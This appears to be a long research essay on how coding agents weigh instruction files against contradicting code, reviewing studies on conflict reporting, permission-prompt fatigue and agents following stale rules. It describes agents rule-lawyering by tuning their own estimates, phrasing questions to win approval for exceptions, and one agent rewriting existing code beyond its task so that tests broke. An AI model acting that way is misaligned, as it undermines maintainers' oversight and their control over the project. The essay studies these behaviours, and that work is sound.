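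The method is balanced and keeps whatever the two sources agree on, but it lacks the first two properties. A variant has both but gives up some of the third. This tradeoff is unavoidable because the more an agent relies on the sources where they agree, the less it can allow for both being wrong.

The test of these methods used a toy kitchen where the agent can turn flour into dough, and dough into cake or toast, but can't reverse either step. The agent tried to avoid actions that would rule out goals it might later turn out to have. With one source favouring cake and the other toast, the best response was to make dough and stop. Adding the two reward functions always failed, because the agent followed the larger reward and made toast. The new method and its variant were the least likely to let one source overwhelm the other, although the agent sometimes did nothing when using them. The kitchen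 is tiny and the agent knows exactly what each action does, so the results mainly illustrate the idea.

In the JSON example, making dough corresponds to putting all of the new feature's conversion in one small function. A maintainer can then switch it between the wrapper and encoding/json by editing one line.

### Do language models weigh evidence well?

Researchers often describe a language model's learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference, as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) does. We can therefore ask how closely the model approximates it, even though a model doesn't normally write out odds before it acts.

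The most favourable evidence is from Nguyen and colleagues. They told language models how precise and how reliable a description was, and compared the models' predictions with the best possible ones. Every model made far too little use of very precise descriptions when it didn't reason step by step, but most came close to the ideal when they did. But instruction files don't include the probability that they are out of date, so a coding agent would have to estimate it.

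Models can also give a single contrary example too much weight. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a model to treat one word as another, for instance to read "letter" as "mouse". Across 870 word pairs, this raised the model's average probability of using the substitute from 0% to 59%. When they added one sentence that used "mouse" in the ordinary way, the model went back to preferring "mouse". The same sentence had almost no effect without the instruction. They tested only one model, with 14 billion parameters. They also cite work by Camassa and Shiller in which models abandoned an instruction after repeated contrary examples.

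In Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, models had to work out a hidden rule, such as which arithmetic operation to use, from up to eight examples. Changing one example to fit a different rule reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 at worst. The effect depended on the changed example's position in the list, although all the examples were equally informative. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

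Different models err in different directions. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, found that about a third of 17 models preferred the answer copied from a nearby example, while most of the others preferred the answer that followed the rule. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), Qwen3 models favoured numerical evidence even when the text was always right and the numbers were wrong, while Llama and Mistral models relied more on text. Two models told to "weigh the evidence" may therefore apply different precedence rules.

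### Checking the agent's weights

Confidence weighting makes even a well-calibrated agent hard to audit. Under strict priority, a reviewer compares the change with a line in a file, but under confidence weighting the reviewer has to check the prior, the two likelihoods, and which imports the agent counted and which it treated as copies. Small changes to these numbers can reverse the result. An agent that started with odds of 20 to 1 instead of 99 to 1 would need only three departures to conclude that the JSON rule had probably lapsed, and nobody could easily show that 20 to 1 was wrong. An agent can therefore rule-lawyer by adjusting its estimates until they permit what it was about to do.

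Explicit norms help somewhat. Kasenberg and Scheutz's earlier paper, *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017), infers norms as logical formulas, partly in response to the criticism that learned reward functions are hard for people to understand and correct. Anyone can read the vacuum robot's four norms and their weights, but their consequences are less obvious. In the phone scenario, halving the weight on damage to the robot would reduce the penalty for vacuuming to 100, slightly less than the 103.96 for interrupting the call, so the robot would damage itself. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of norms, which makes the method impractical when there are many.

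### Rules that people ignore

The most fundamental problem with the worked example is that it considers only two possibilities: either the rule is in force and mostly obeyed, or it has lapsed. A rule can also be in force and widely ignored, like the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner.

Suppose the agent gives this third possibility 5% of the probability it had assigned to the rule being in force. The starting odds are then 94.05 for a rule that is in force and mostly obeyed, 4.95 for one that is in force but ignored, and 1 for one that has lapsed. Developers who ignore a rule behave as they would without it, so they also depart from it with probability 0.6. After five independent departures, the odds become about 0.39 to 4.95 to 1. That makes the odds 5.3 to 1 that the rule is still in force, whereas the simpler calculation gave 243 to 99 against.

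Further departures cannot push the odds below 4.95 to 1, because the last two possibilities predict the same behaviour. This is a reason to cap the weight of behaviour. An agent that thinks a live rule has a 5% chance of being ignored should never let departures alone shift the odds by more than a factor of 20. The cap also limits the error from copies the agent fails to recognise.

Other evidence can still change the odds that the rule has lapsed. A maintainer's comment such as "we don't bother with the wrappers any more" is much more likely if the rule has lapsed than if people are merely ignoring it, while a rejected import suggests that the rule still holds. The cap therefore makes confidence weighting similar to the version of the practice view that relies on sanctions, except that the agent keeps a record of its uncertainty.

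A cap still requires judgement, since somebody has to choose the 5%. With 1% instead, the odds could fall to about even. But the cap is a single number that maintainers can write into the instruction file and a reviewer can check. Its main drawback is that an agent will go on favouring a stale rule if the code is the only evidence against it. In the example, the agent is left with about a 16% chance that the rule has lapsed. Reading more code that breaks the rule will hardly change that figure, though a maintainer could settle the matter in one sentence.

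## The view that the agent should ask a person

Under escalation, an agent facing the JSON conflict would stop before writing any conversion code and ask a maintainer whether the ban on encoding/json still holds.

The best argument for asking a person is that a rule's author knows better than anyone who reads the code whether the rule is stale. The imports, the version history and the age of the rule are only clues to what the author would say. And only the author, or whoever now has authority over the file, can end the rule, however strong the evidence that it is stale.

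Asking also lets the maintainer settle the conflict knowingly. An agent often can't tell from an approved import whether the maintainer noticed the conflict or meant to settle it. An agent that asks honestly and follows the answer avoids both rule-lawyering and silent erosion, because it claims no exception for itself and hides nothing from the maintainer.

### Four separate acts

When people say that an agent should "raise" a conflict, they may mean any of four things:

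1. Noticing: the agent recognises that the rule forbids what the surrounding code does.
2. Reporting: the agent picks a side, finishes the feature and mentions the conflict in its closing message.
3. Asking: the agent stops before it writes the code and waits for an answer.
4. Recording: somebody with authority writes the answer into the instruction file, by deleting the rule, adding an exception or confirming that the rule stands.

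An agent can do any of the first three without going on to the next. If a coding agent reports a conflict and carries on, the maintainer is left with finished code to accept or reject, and accepting is less work. If the agent asks but no one records the answer, that settles only one feature. The agent will have to ask again in the next session, which starts with the same rule and the same imports.

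### How often models raise a conflict

Language models are much better at noticing conflicts than at mentioning them. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with 100 requests, such as writing an email or planning a trip, gives each one six kinds of constraint, and then adds constraints that contradict the originals. For example, one email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

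The researchers first asked models whether an instruction contained a conflict. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% and DeepSeek-R1 91.5% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. They then gave models the conflicting instructions as ordinary requests. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it mentioned the conflict in only 45% of cases. This included 36% in which it asked the user what to do and 9% in which it chose a resolution itself and said so.

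Telling a model to ask about conflicts helps, but it also leads to needless questions. He and colleagues added a prompt that told four models from 2024 to look for conflicts and ask about them. The share of conflicting requests that led to a question rose from 7% or less to between 82% and 96%. But the models also asked for clarification on 22% to 53% of requests that contained no conflict. GPT-4o asked on 96% of requests with a conflict and 40% of those without one. If one task in 20 contained a conflict, a model with those rates would ask roughly five useful questions and 38 needless ones in every 100 tasks.

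*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that models raised conflicts even less often. The researchers built a benchmark called WhoWins and ran it on 14 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each of its 1,080 scenarios has up to five instructions that no single reply can satisfy. For example, the operator, the repository's configuration, the user, a tool's output and a saved note may each specify a different capitalisation for the same field names. The researchers scored 1,887,356 replies, mainly to see which instruction the models followed. When two instructions conflicted, no model flagged the conflict or hedged in more than 2.92% of the replies that followed one of them.

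They identified these replies by searching for fixed phrases, so they may have missed some. The figure also excludes replies that followed neither instruction, some of which were questions. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models took no action in roughly a fifth of their replies, mostly because they asked for missing content, not about the conflict. In one case, the repository's configuration and a saved note prescribed different orders for cleaning up some records. The larger gpt-oss model asked for the records but not which order to use, and said it would follow the repository's.

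Both benchmarks test conflicts between instructions, not between a written rule and observed behaviour. The JSON conflict is probably harder to notice, because only one side is stated in words and the agent has to work out the other from the code.

Training can make agents ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to ask for clarification, and the agent did so on 85.6% of instructions with missing details. Across both complete and incomplete instructions, it correctly judged whether to ask about 84% of the time. Missing details are a different problem from conflicts, but the result suggests that developers could get agents like those in the other two studies to ask more often.

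### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asked about every conflict would be very hard to work with, so the view needs a threshold for asking. As in the previous section, the expected loss is pB from breaking the rule and (1 − p)F from following it, where p is the probability that the rule is in force.

An agent that doesn't ask should choose the smaller of these losses. If it asks and gets the right answer, it loses only c, the cost of the delay and the interruption. It should therefore ask when

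c < min(pB, (1 − p)F).

With B = 100 and F = 10, the same ten-to-one ratio as before, the threshold varies with p:

| Probability that the rule is in force | Expected loss from breaking it | Expected loss from following it | Ask if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 5 |

A question is most valuable when the expected losses from following the rule and from not following it are equal, which here happens when the probability that the rule is in force is 1 in 11. At even odds, where the agent is least sure whether the rule is in force, a question is only about half as valuable, because following the rule is already the safer bet. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level will therefore ask some of its questions in the wrong cases.

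Several research systems make the same comparison. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) asks if and only if the value of asking, minus a penalty for the message, exceeds the value of acting immediately. The penalty is zero up to a set number of words, then grows with the length of the message. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a similar agent on 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best manually tuned agents, and its advantage was largest when the penalty for asking was high.

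*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer has no value as information if it doesn't change what the agent believes, what it is authorised to do, or how good its options are. If the agent would call the wrapper whatever the maintainer said, it has no reason to interrupt her for this feature.

That is nearly true in the JSON example, where F is tiny. With F = 0.1 and p = 0.7, the question is worth 0.03, and the agent should call the wrapper without asking. But the formula covers only the current feature. If the project will add 200 more pieces of JSON code and somebody records the answer, the same question is worth about 200 × 0.03 = 6, so it can be worth asking as long as the answer lasts.

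The formula also treats c as fixed, although the tenth interruption in an afternoon bothers a person more than the first. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) handles this by giving the agent a budget of interruptions. In tests with three GPT models, the budgeted agent earned three to four more reward points than an agent that judged each question on its own, with the same expected burden on the user. The second agent considered how much a question would raise its confidence but not how much was at stake, so the comparison doesn't directly test the formula above.

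Selective asking seems to help in other tests too. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long tasks and let agents ask for them. Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of its attempts at a set of simulated office tasks, but gained more per question than any other model on any of the tests. Frequent asking can also help. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions in every domain, and its success rate on software tasks rose by 22 percentage points to 91% when it could ask, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79%.

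### Approval without scrutiny

Suppose now that the person, who has so far always been right, is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the rule is in force. At p = 0.7, an agent that does what she says has an expected loss of 0.05 × (70 + 3) = 3.65 from her mistakes. Following the rule without asking has an expected loss of only 3, so asking makes things worse even if the question itself adds no loss. An agent that knew her error rate would follow the rule even if she said it had lapsed, so asking her would not change what it did.

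The evidence suggests that many people do worse than this when they supervise agents. It comes mostly from permission prompts, in which an agent asks whether it may take an action, such as running a command or reading a file. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or reject each action still approved 40.3% of those that went too far.

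Not all of these approvals were mistakes. The most popular extra was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved, and many of them may have been glad of the call. But 35% let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

Developers report similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, but 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. That figure was 61% among users who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, not significantly lower than among the rest. A maintainer who would catch a bad import in a code review may therefore still approve it without close review when the agent asks about it.

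The number of permission requests is part of the problem. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts may deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but together with the survey answers it suggests that an approval often carries little information.

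Approval prompts often make it hard for people to review an agent's actions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action had been approved automatically, often because the user had turned off the prompts to avoid seeing hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files.

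A question about a rule should be much rarer than a permission prompt. It is about which practice the project should follow, so a maintainer can answer it without working out what a command does. But if it appears in the same window as 50 requests to run tests, the maintainer will probably approve it just as automatically.

The wording of the question also matters. "The wrappers look unused, OK to import encoding/json directly?" encourages a yes and doesn't mention that a rule forbids the import. An agent could get almost any exception approved this way, evading the rules with a person's approval. An agent asking fairly would quote the rule, say that the number of direct imports hasn't grown since the rule was written, and ask whether the rule still applies.

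Some products reduce the burden by letting a language model approve actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that this is often the only alternative commercial agents offer to asking the user, who may have little or no control over the model's decisions. Model approval may work well for spotting dangerous commands, but it can't settle whether a rule is stale, because a person has the authority to decide that and the approving model has no more authority than the agent.

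### Asking the wrong person

The person in the session is usually the developer who wants the feature. She may have no say over the JSON rule and may not know why it exists. She also has a reason to prefer whichever answer gets the feature finished today. A manager who authorises a breach may likewise be waiving another team's rule.

Research on clarification mostly assumes a single user who knows what they want. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks with missing information, considers whether the user can answer a question as well as whether the answer would help. It warns that excess questions can waste the user's effort and add irrelevant material to what the agent has to read. A rule conflict adds a third condition, because someone may be able to answer but lack the authority to do so.

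An agent can often use the version history to find out whom to ask, and some projects also list an owner for each file. If the developer in the session has no authority over the rule, the agent can treat her answer as evidence about the rule, as the previous section describes, but shouldn't treat it as a repeal. It can follow the rule for now and draft a question for her to pass on to the owner. This is slower, which raises c, so fewer conflicts will be worth asking about.

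### Answers that nobody records

Even a good answer from the right person does little for the next session if it stays in a chat window. People seem reluctant to turn their answers into standing rules. One group in Yan's experiment could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or be asked each time about four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. In 114 of the 140 rules, they chose to be asked. During the simulated day, 148 actions beyond the task went ahead in this group, 133 of them because a person had approved them on the spot.

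Asking a person each time keeps the decision flexible, which is reasonable for spending money but works poorly for a coding rule that applies identically in hundreds of sessions. Different developers will answer differently, and each approval adds another forbidden import to the code that later agents read. The rule can gradually lose its effect even though a person approved every exception. Few people would notice this from the records, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

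An agent shouldn't fix this by turning approvals into rules on its own. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals, which may only reflect fatigue, as a stable preference. They also recommend distinguishing refusal of a single action from rejection of a whole approach. A maintainer who refuses a direct import in billing/invoice.go may object to it in that file or to direct imports in general, and the two objections lead to different rules.

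The agent can instead propose the wording for the maintainer to accept. Along with the feature, it could submit a one-line change to the instruction file, such as "Direct use of encoding/json is allowed in the export folder until a wrapper supports indentation." The maintainer can then see exactly what the exception covers and narrow it. If the maintainer says the ban still holds, a line saying that the old imports are awaiting migration would spare the next agent the same question.

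### When nobody answers

Many coding agents run overnight or in automated jobs with nobody watching. The maintainer may be on holiday, or the file may have no owner because its author has left. An agent that waits for an answer will finish nothing, and its users will soon tell it to stop asking.

In some cases the agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. If it keeps the new feature's JSON conversion in one small function, it can finish the rest and leave the question for the maintainer to answer before the code is merged. But some actions, such as deleting customer records, can't be done provisionally.

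In either case, the agent needs a default to act on until the person answers. Escalation doesn't supply one, so the default has to come from one of the other four views.

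## What coding agents do when the code contradicts their instructions

How well any default works depends on whether the file or the code is more often out of date when they disagree. It also depends on what agents do when nobody has told them which to follow, because a default that goes against their usual behavior needs more enforcement.

### Whether the file or the code is out of date

Ghimire and Damian checked two kinds of claims in instruction files and got different results for the two. A path claim gives the location of something, such as "API handlers live in src/server/routes/". A dependency rule, such as the JSON rule, restricts what one part of a program may import.

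The path claims were nearly always right. A program looked for 41,090 claimed paths and couldn't find 5.3% of them. Many of these weren't errors, because the program had also picked up examples and generated files. After reviewing a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that 2.2% of all claims were wrong. The figure for READMEs, which describe a project to human readers, was 3.5%.

About 56% of the real errors had been wrong from the start. Some named folders in a planned layout that nobody built. The other 44% had gone stale because somebody later moved or deleted the file. Developers had fixed 61% of the stale claims by the end of the study, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been out of date for a median of 59 days.

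The dependency rules did much worse. Existing code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those were still broken at the end. The checking program found only four rules that held at first and were broken later. The true number of broken rules is probably higher, because researchers re-examined 40 rules that seemed intact and found that the program had missed a violation in five of them.

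In 26 of the 33 cases, all the forbidden imports were older than the project's first instruction file. The rule was therefore newer than the code, and the maintainers apparently wanted to change the code. Maintainers can also abandon a new rule, but the study followed a typical file for only 67 days, which leaves little time for that.

When an instruction file gives a wrong path, the error is in the file, often because the code has since changed, but when code breaks a dependency rule, the code is usually older than the rule. An agent that always assumes the file is outdated, or always assumes it is current, will be wrong about one of these two kinds of conflict.

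### How often people update the files

Findings on how often people edit these files seem to conflict. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed since they were added. In Zarzycki's census, developers had edited 81.8% of instruction sets after creating them.

Much of the gap probably comes from what the studies counted. The census covers active projects that at least 1,000 GitHub users have starred, and busy projects have more occasions to edit their files. It also treats a project's main AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as one instruction set, so an edit to either counts. When the files are counted separately, 80.0% of the AGENTS.md files and 67.7% of the CLAUDE.md files had changed. Other samples fall in between. Ghimire and Damian found that 62% of their files had changed, and an earlier study by Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found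 that half of the AGENTS.md files had.

Neither headline figure measures how many files are up to date. A developer may edit a file to add a line about commit messages without rereading the line about print(). An unedited file may still be accurate if the code it describes hasn't changed.

Developers don't seem to neglect instruction files that an agent generated more than they neglect others. In the census, they had edited 82.4% of the instruction sets that showed signs of an agent's setup command and 81.7% of the rest. In its catalogue of common mistakes, *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "init fossilization" for a file that such a command generates and nobody reviews afterwards.

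The share of projects with a stale file looks much larger than the share of stale lines. Treude and Baltes, whose work Ghimire and Damian build on, found that the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 repositories referred to code that no longer existed. This is roughly consistent with an error rate of 2.2% per path claim. The median project makes nine such claims, so if errors were independent, it would have an 18% chance of at least one error.

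Well-maintained projects also contain stale instructions. Xu and Wu describe a file at Supabase, a database company, that told agents not to use features from version 19 of React, an interface library. The company's dashboard had already moved to that version, but the instruction stayed in place for 13 days. Every session that loaded the file during that time received the wrong version number.

### Compliance in real projects

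Ghimire and Damian also looked at 7,480 later commits that touched code covered by a dependency rule. Five of the 1,728 commits with traces of a coding agent broke a rule (0.29%), compared with nine of the other 5,752 (0.16%). With so few violations, the difference could easily be chance. The researchers estimate that a firm answer would need about seven times as many commits.

Rates this low don't show that agents resist bad examples, because most of the commits probably didn't need the forbidden import. A commit that needs no JSON conversion, for example, automatically complies with the JSON rule.

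A broader study of real commits found much lower compliance. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) extracted instructions from 621 versions of instruction files and selected those that an outsider could check by looking at the changed files. For each instruction, a language model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of examples, each pair containing one compliant and one non-compliant example. The researchers kept a script if it handled at least two of the pairs correctly and another script agreed with it on most of the pairs it passed. They then ran each instruction's scripts on commits that agents had made while the instruction file version it came from was in force.

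On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. They followed 54.4% of the 2,053 instructions every time and never followed 37.3%. This split arises partly because half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and about a quarter applied to only one. But even among instructions that applied to at least five commits, agents followed 86.2% either every time or never.

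These numbers call for a lot of caution. When Voria and colleagues reviewed 94 of the accepted scripts by hand, only 71.3% checked what the instruction required. Many of the faulty ones treated an example in the file as a literal requirement, which makes the agents' compliance look lower than it is. Other scripts passed any commit in which they found nothing to check, which makes compliance look higher. The study also doesn't show what the agents would have done without the instruction.

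The scripts inspected the whole of each changed file, including the parts that the agent hadn't touched. An agent that followed the rule by adding a wrapper call would therefore fail the check if the file already imported encoding/json. Some of the instructions that agents "never" followed may be rules that the code was already breaking. Researchers have to create conflicts between rules and code to find out how agents handle them.

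### When the written standard is worse than the code

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) put ten coding rules in a file called STYLE.md and added working code that broke either four or all ten of them. The rules covered, for example, how to round money, how to read a field from incoming data and whether timestamps include a time zone. When the code broke only four rules, the other six served as a control.

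The agents then wrote a series of small functions. They saw each task only after finishing the previous one, so they couldn't read ahead. The tasks also needed different arithmetic, which kept the agents from solving them all with a single template. Every function required a new decision on each of the ten matters.

In all 39 trials, the agents followed the written standard on every contested decision and left the contradicting code unchanged. This held for three models in one agent program and for a second agent program.

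The agents could have followed the standard simply because the models prefer good code and the standard described it. To test this, the researchers reversed the two, so the standard required the worse practice and the code showed the better one. The agents still followed the standard, storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, and using timestamps without a time zone.

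A further comparison measured the effect of the standard itself, with ten trials in each condition and 3,385 decisions in total:

| What the agent had to go on | Decisions written the better way |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| Only the code, which showed the better way | 33% |
| A standard that required the worse way | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated standard is better than leaving it in place. That is right if the maintainers know the standard is outdated. If they aren't sure, deleting it could make decisions worse, because a correct standard raises the share of good decisions from 33% to 100%, while a bad one lowers it from 33% to zero. On these figures, and assuming all decisions matter equally, deleting a standard improves the expected result only if it is more than about 67% likely to be bad.

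The middle row also matters for the view that practice should win, because it shows that deleting the rule was not enough to make the agents adopt the project's convention. They had good code in front of them and no rule against copying it, but they wrote two thirds of the decisions some other way.

### Forty projects with stale files

Xu and Wu tested conflicts in ordinary feature requests. They built 40 small Python projects, each with a few working modules, passing tests and an instruction file that contradicted the code. Each requested feature involved four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. There were 16 kinds of choice, including print versus logging and two ways of storing money. Each kind appeared in both directions, so a model's general tendency to use logging, for example, couldn't explain the results.

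The researchers gave the projects to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Sol. In half of the 320 runs, they added a sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if documentation and code disagree, and to list the inconsistencies in its final reply. Each agent worked on every project twice with the sentence and twice without it.

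Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices matched the stale file and 4.2% matched the code. The rest matched neither. The agents differed much more in what they did about the conflict:

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices matching the file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices matching the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices matching the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
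| Runs that reported a conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that reported a conflict, with the sentence | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, with the sentence | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Claude Code detected the conflict almost every time but still mostly followed CLAUDE.md. In one reply, it listed four modules that used logging and other conventions "which go against CLAUDE.md", treating the code as wrong. A maintainer who read the reply would at least learn that either the code or the file needed correcting.

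Codex CLI usually followed the instruction file without comment. In a quarter of its runs, it also changed the old code to match, removing a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. Strict priority requires this if violations in the old code count too. In one project, the agent replaced a defined list of column types with plain text values, and the original tests could no longer find the list. The original tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs with rewrites.

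In every failed run in the experiment, the agent had rewritten existing code. When the agents followed the stale file only in new code, the tests still passed. The immediate harm in those runs was inconsistent code, which slows reviewers but doesn't stop the program from working. Tests can miss more serious harm, such as progress messages that never reach the logs.

Mohammadi and colleagues also found that agents differed in how often they reported a problem. In a separate test, they removed every fact the agent needed for its task. In all eight trials, Claude Code running an Opus model reported that it couldn't proceed. With a Sonnet model it did so in two of eight, and Codex CLI running GPT-5 never did. People who rely on an agent to mention conflicts therefore need to check that their agent and model do so.

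Explicitly asking the agent to report conflicts seems to help a great deal. Codex CLI made two reports in 80 runs without the request and 80 with it. But every project contained conflicts, so the experiment couldn't show whether the request causes false alarms in projects without them.

### Why agents follow the file

Xu and Wu attribute the results to how the instruction file and the code reach the model. Claude Code inserts the instruction file into a user message and adds that the model must follow it exactly. Codex CLI also puts the file in a user message, but without the emphatic wording. The model sees the code later, as output from a file-reading tool. The instruction hierarchy ranks user messages above tool output, so on this account, training a model on the hierarchy also leads it to favor an outdated line in the instruction file over the code.

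As the explanation predicted, agents followed the instruction file even after noticing that it conflicted with the code. Also as predicted, they followed the code when instructed to prefer it, since doing so was then following an instruction.

But other explanations make the same predictions. An agent might follow the file because a rule states what somebody wants, while code shows only what somebody did. That agent would also notice the conflict, keep to the rule, and switch once told that the code takes precedence.

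The earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt that delivery alone explains which source agents follow. Its rules were in STYLE.md, which coding agents don't normally load at the start of a session. If the agents opened it as they opened the code, both sources arrived as tool output, and the agents still followed the written standard every time. But the task may have told them to follow the standard, which would have given it the force of an instruction. Mohammadi and colleagues say that their results don't separate the effect of the standard's authority from the effects of its being in prose and of the order in which the agents read the sources.

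The way the file was delivered also can't explain why Claude Code followed it more often for some kinds of choices than for others. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration, although those instructions were in the same message as the rest. It may have judged that some conventions were riskier to change.

A direct test would put the same rule in an automatically loaded file in some runs and in a file the agent has to open in others. If compliance depends on how the rule reaches the agent, agents should follow it much less often when they have to open the file. Developers could then change which source agents follow by moving the text. If agents follow written rules wherever they find them, moving the text won't help, and a project will need an explicit statement of precedence.

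### When the rule is right and the code is wrong

In all 40 of Xu and Wu's projects, the file was deliberately out of date, so following the code was always right. The experiment therefore shows that the sentence can make agents follow the code, but not that it helps them choose better when either source might be wrong.

An agent that applied the sentence to the JSON rule would import encoding/json for the 108th time. The sentence would also hold back migrations such as the one away from MUI, as the practice view does. Xu and Wu recommend that makers of coding agents build the same precedence into their products, where it would affect every such migration.

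Without the sentence, about 90% of choices followed the file, and with it about 91% followed the code. If the sentence had the same effect in projects where the rule is right, it would almost exactly swap the agents' successes and failures, so following the recommendation would improve their choices only if the file was outdated in at least about half of all conflicts.

For dependency rules, the real share is probably far below half, since the forbidden imports usually came before the rule. For conventions such as print versus logging, it could well be higher, but none of these studies measured it. The sentence may therefore suit a project whose file mostly records old habits and harm one in the middle of a migration.

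Much of the benefit might not depend on deciding whether the code or the instructions take precedence. The sentence also stopped the rewrites, which had caused all the test failures, and made both agents report the conflict every time. A narrower instruction could tell agents to leave existing code alone unless asked and to report each conflict. Maintainers could then decide which source to correct, although new code would still follow the file in the meantime. Xu and Wu tested only the full sentence, so the effect of each part is unknown.

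### Rules and descriptions phrased as commands

A better instruction might distinguish the file's descriptions of the code from its rules. Xu and Wu suggest that developers train models to check descriptions, such as the line about print(), against the code. Rules such as "Run the tests before you commit" would still apply whatever the code looks like.

Rules and descriptions are hard to tell apart when a description is worded as an instruction, as the print() line is. In Zarzycki's census, an average of 52.6% of a project's statements were rules and 29.8% were descriptions, while the rest were mostly commands to run and pointers to other documents. A language model classified the statements, and a human reviewer agreed with it on rule versus description in 82% to 83% of cases. The model could easily classify a line like the one about print() as a rule.

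A line that the code contradicts can still be a rule. Code can't contradict "Run the tests", but it can contradict the ban on encoding/json, and both are rules. An agent that treated every contradicted line as an outdated description would discard the rules that maintainers write to change existing code.

The version history is a better clue, because an agent can use it to compare the line with the code as it stood when someone added the line. If the code already broke the line then, the line was either a mistaken description or a statement of what the author wanted, and a ban with 107 exceptions is much more likely to be the latter. If the code matched the line at first and the team later replaced print with logging throughout the project, the line is probably an outdated description.

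Maintainers can make the check unnecessary by marking which lines are goals. Ghimire and Damian recommend stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For the JSON rule, one line would do: "New code uses the wrappers; existing direct imports stay until we migrate them." An agent that read this would know that the 107 imports don't count against the rule, and that it shouldn't convert them while adding a feature.

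The commit history helps least when the code followed an instruction at first and then gradually departed from it, because a team that adopted a new convention leaves much the same record as a team that stopped following a rule it still wanted.

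## Whether observed violations wear a rule away

When a team gradually stops following a rule it still wants, each violation becomes an example for whoever works on the code next. Even a current, clearly worded rule can lose its effect if people or agents stop following it once they see others break it. Researchers have measured how strongly seeing violations affects compliance in people and, more recently, in language models.

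### People who see others break a rule

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the basic task, participants move a circle past a traffic light to a finishing line, and the rule is to wait at the light until it turns green. They start with 20 units of money and lose one every second, so waiting costs them about half of what they could earn. They act anonymously and alone, nobody punishes violations, and breaking the rule harms no one. Even so, 70% waited. The share was 58% among participants who first had to answer questions about how waiting would affect their earnings.

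In a further experiment, participants did the task once alone and then again with up to six other circles on the screen, which replayed the moves of earlier participants. On the second attempt, 77% of participants without peers followed the rule. A single violator in a group of two or more lowered compliance by about eight percentage points, and six violators out of six lowered it to 55%. Compliance depended on the share of violators rather than their number. Peers who all obeyed made almost no difference.

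Participants then did the task a third time, again alone. The researchers estimate that people whose peers had all broken the rule were about 12 percentage points more likely to break it this time than people whose peers had all obeyed. After seeing violations, people also thought breaking the rule was less inappropriate than before, though they thought following it was just as appropriate.

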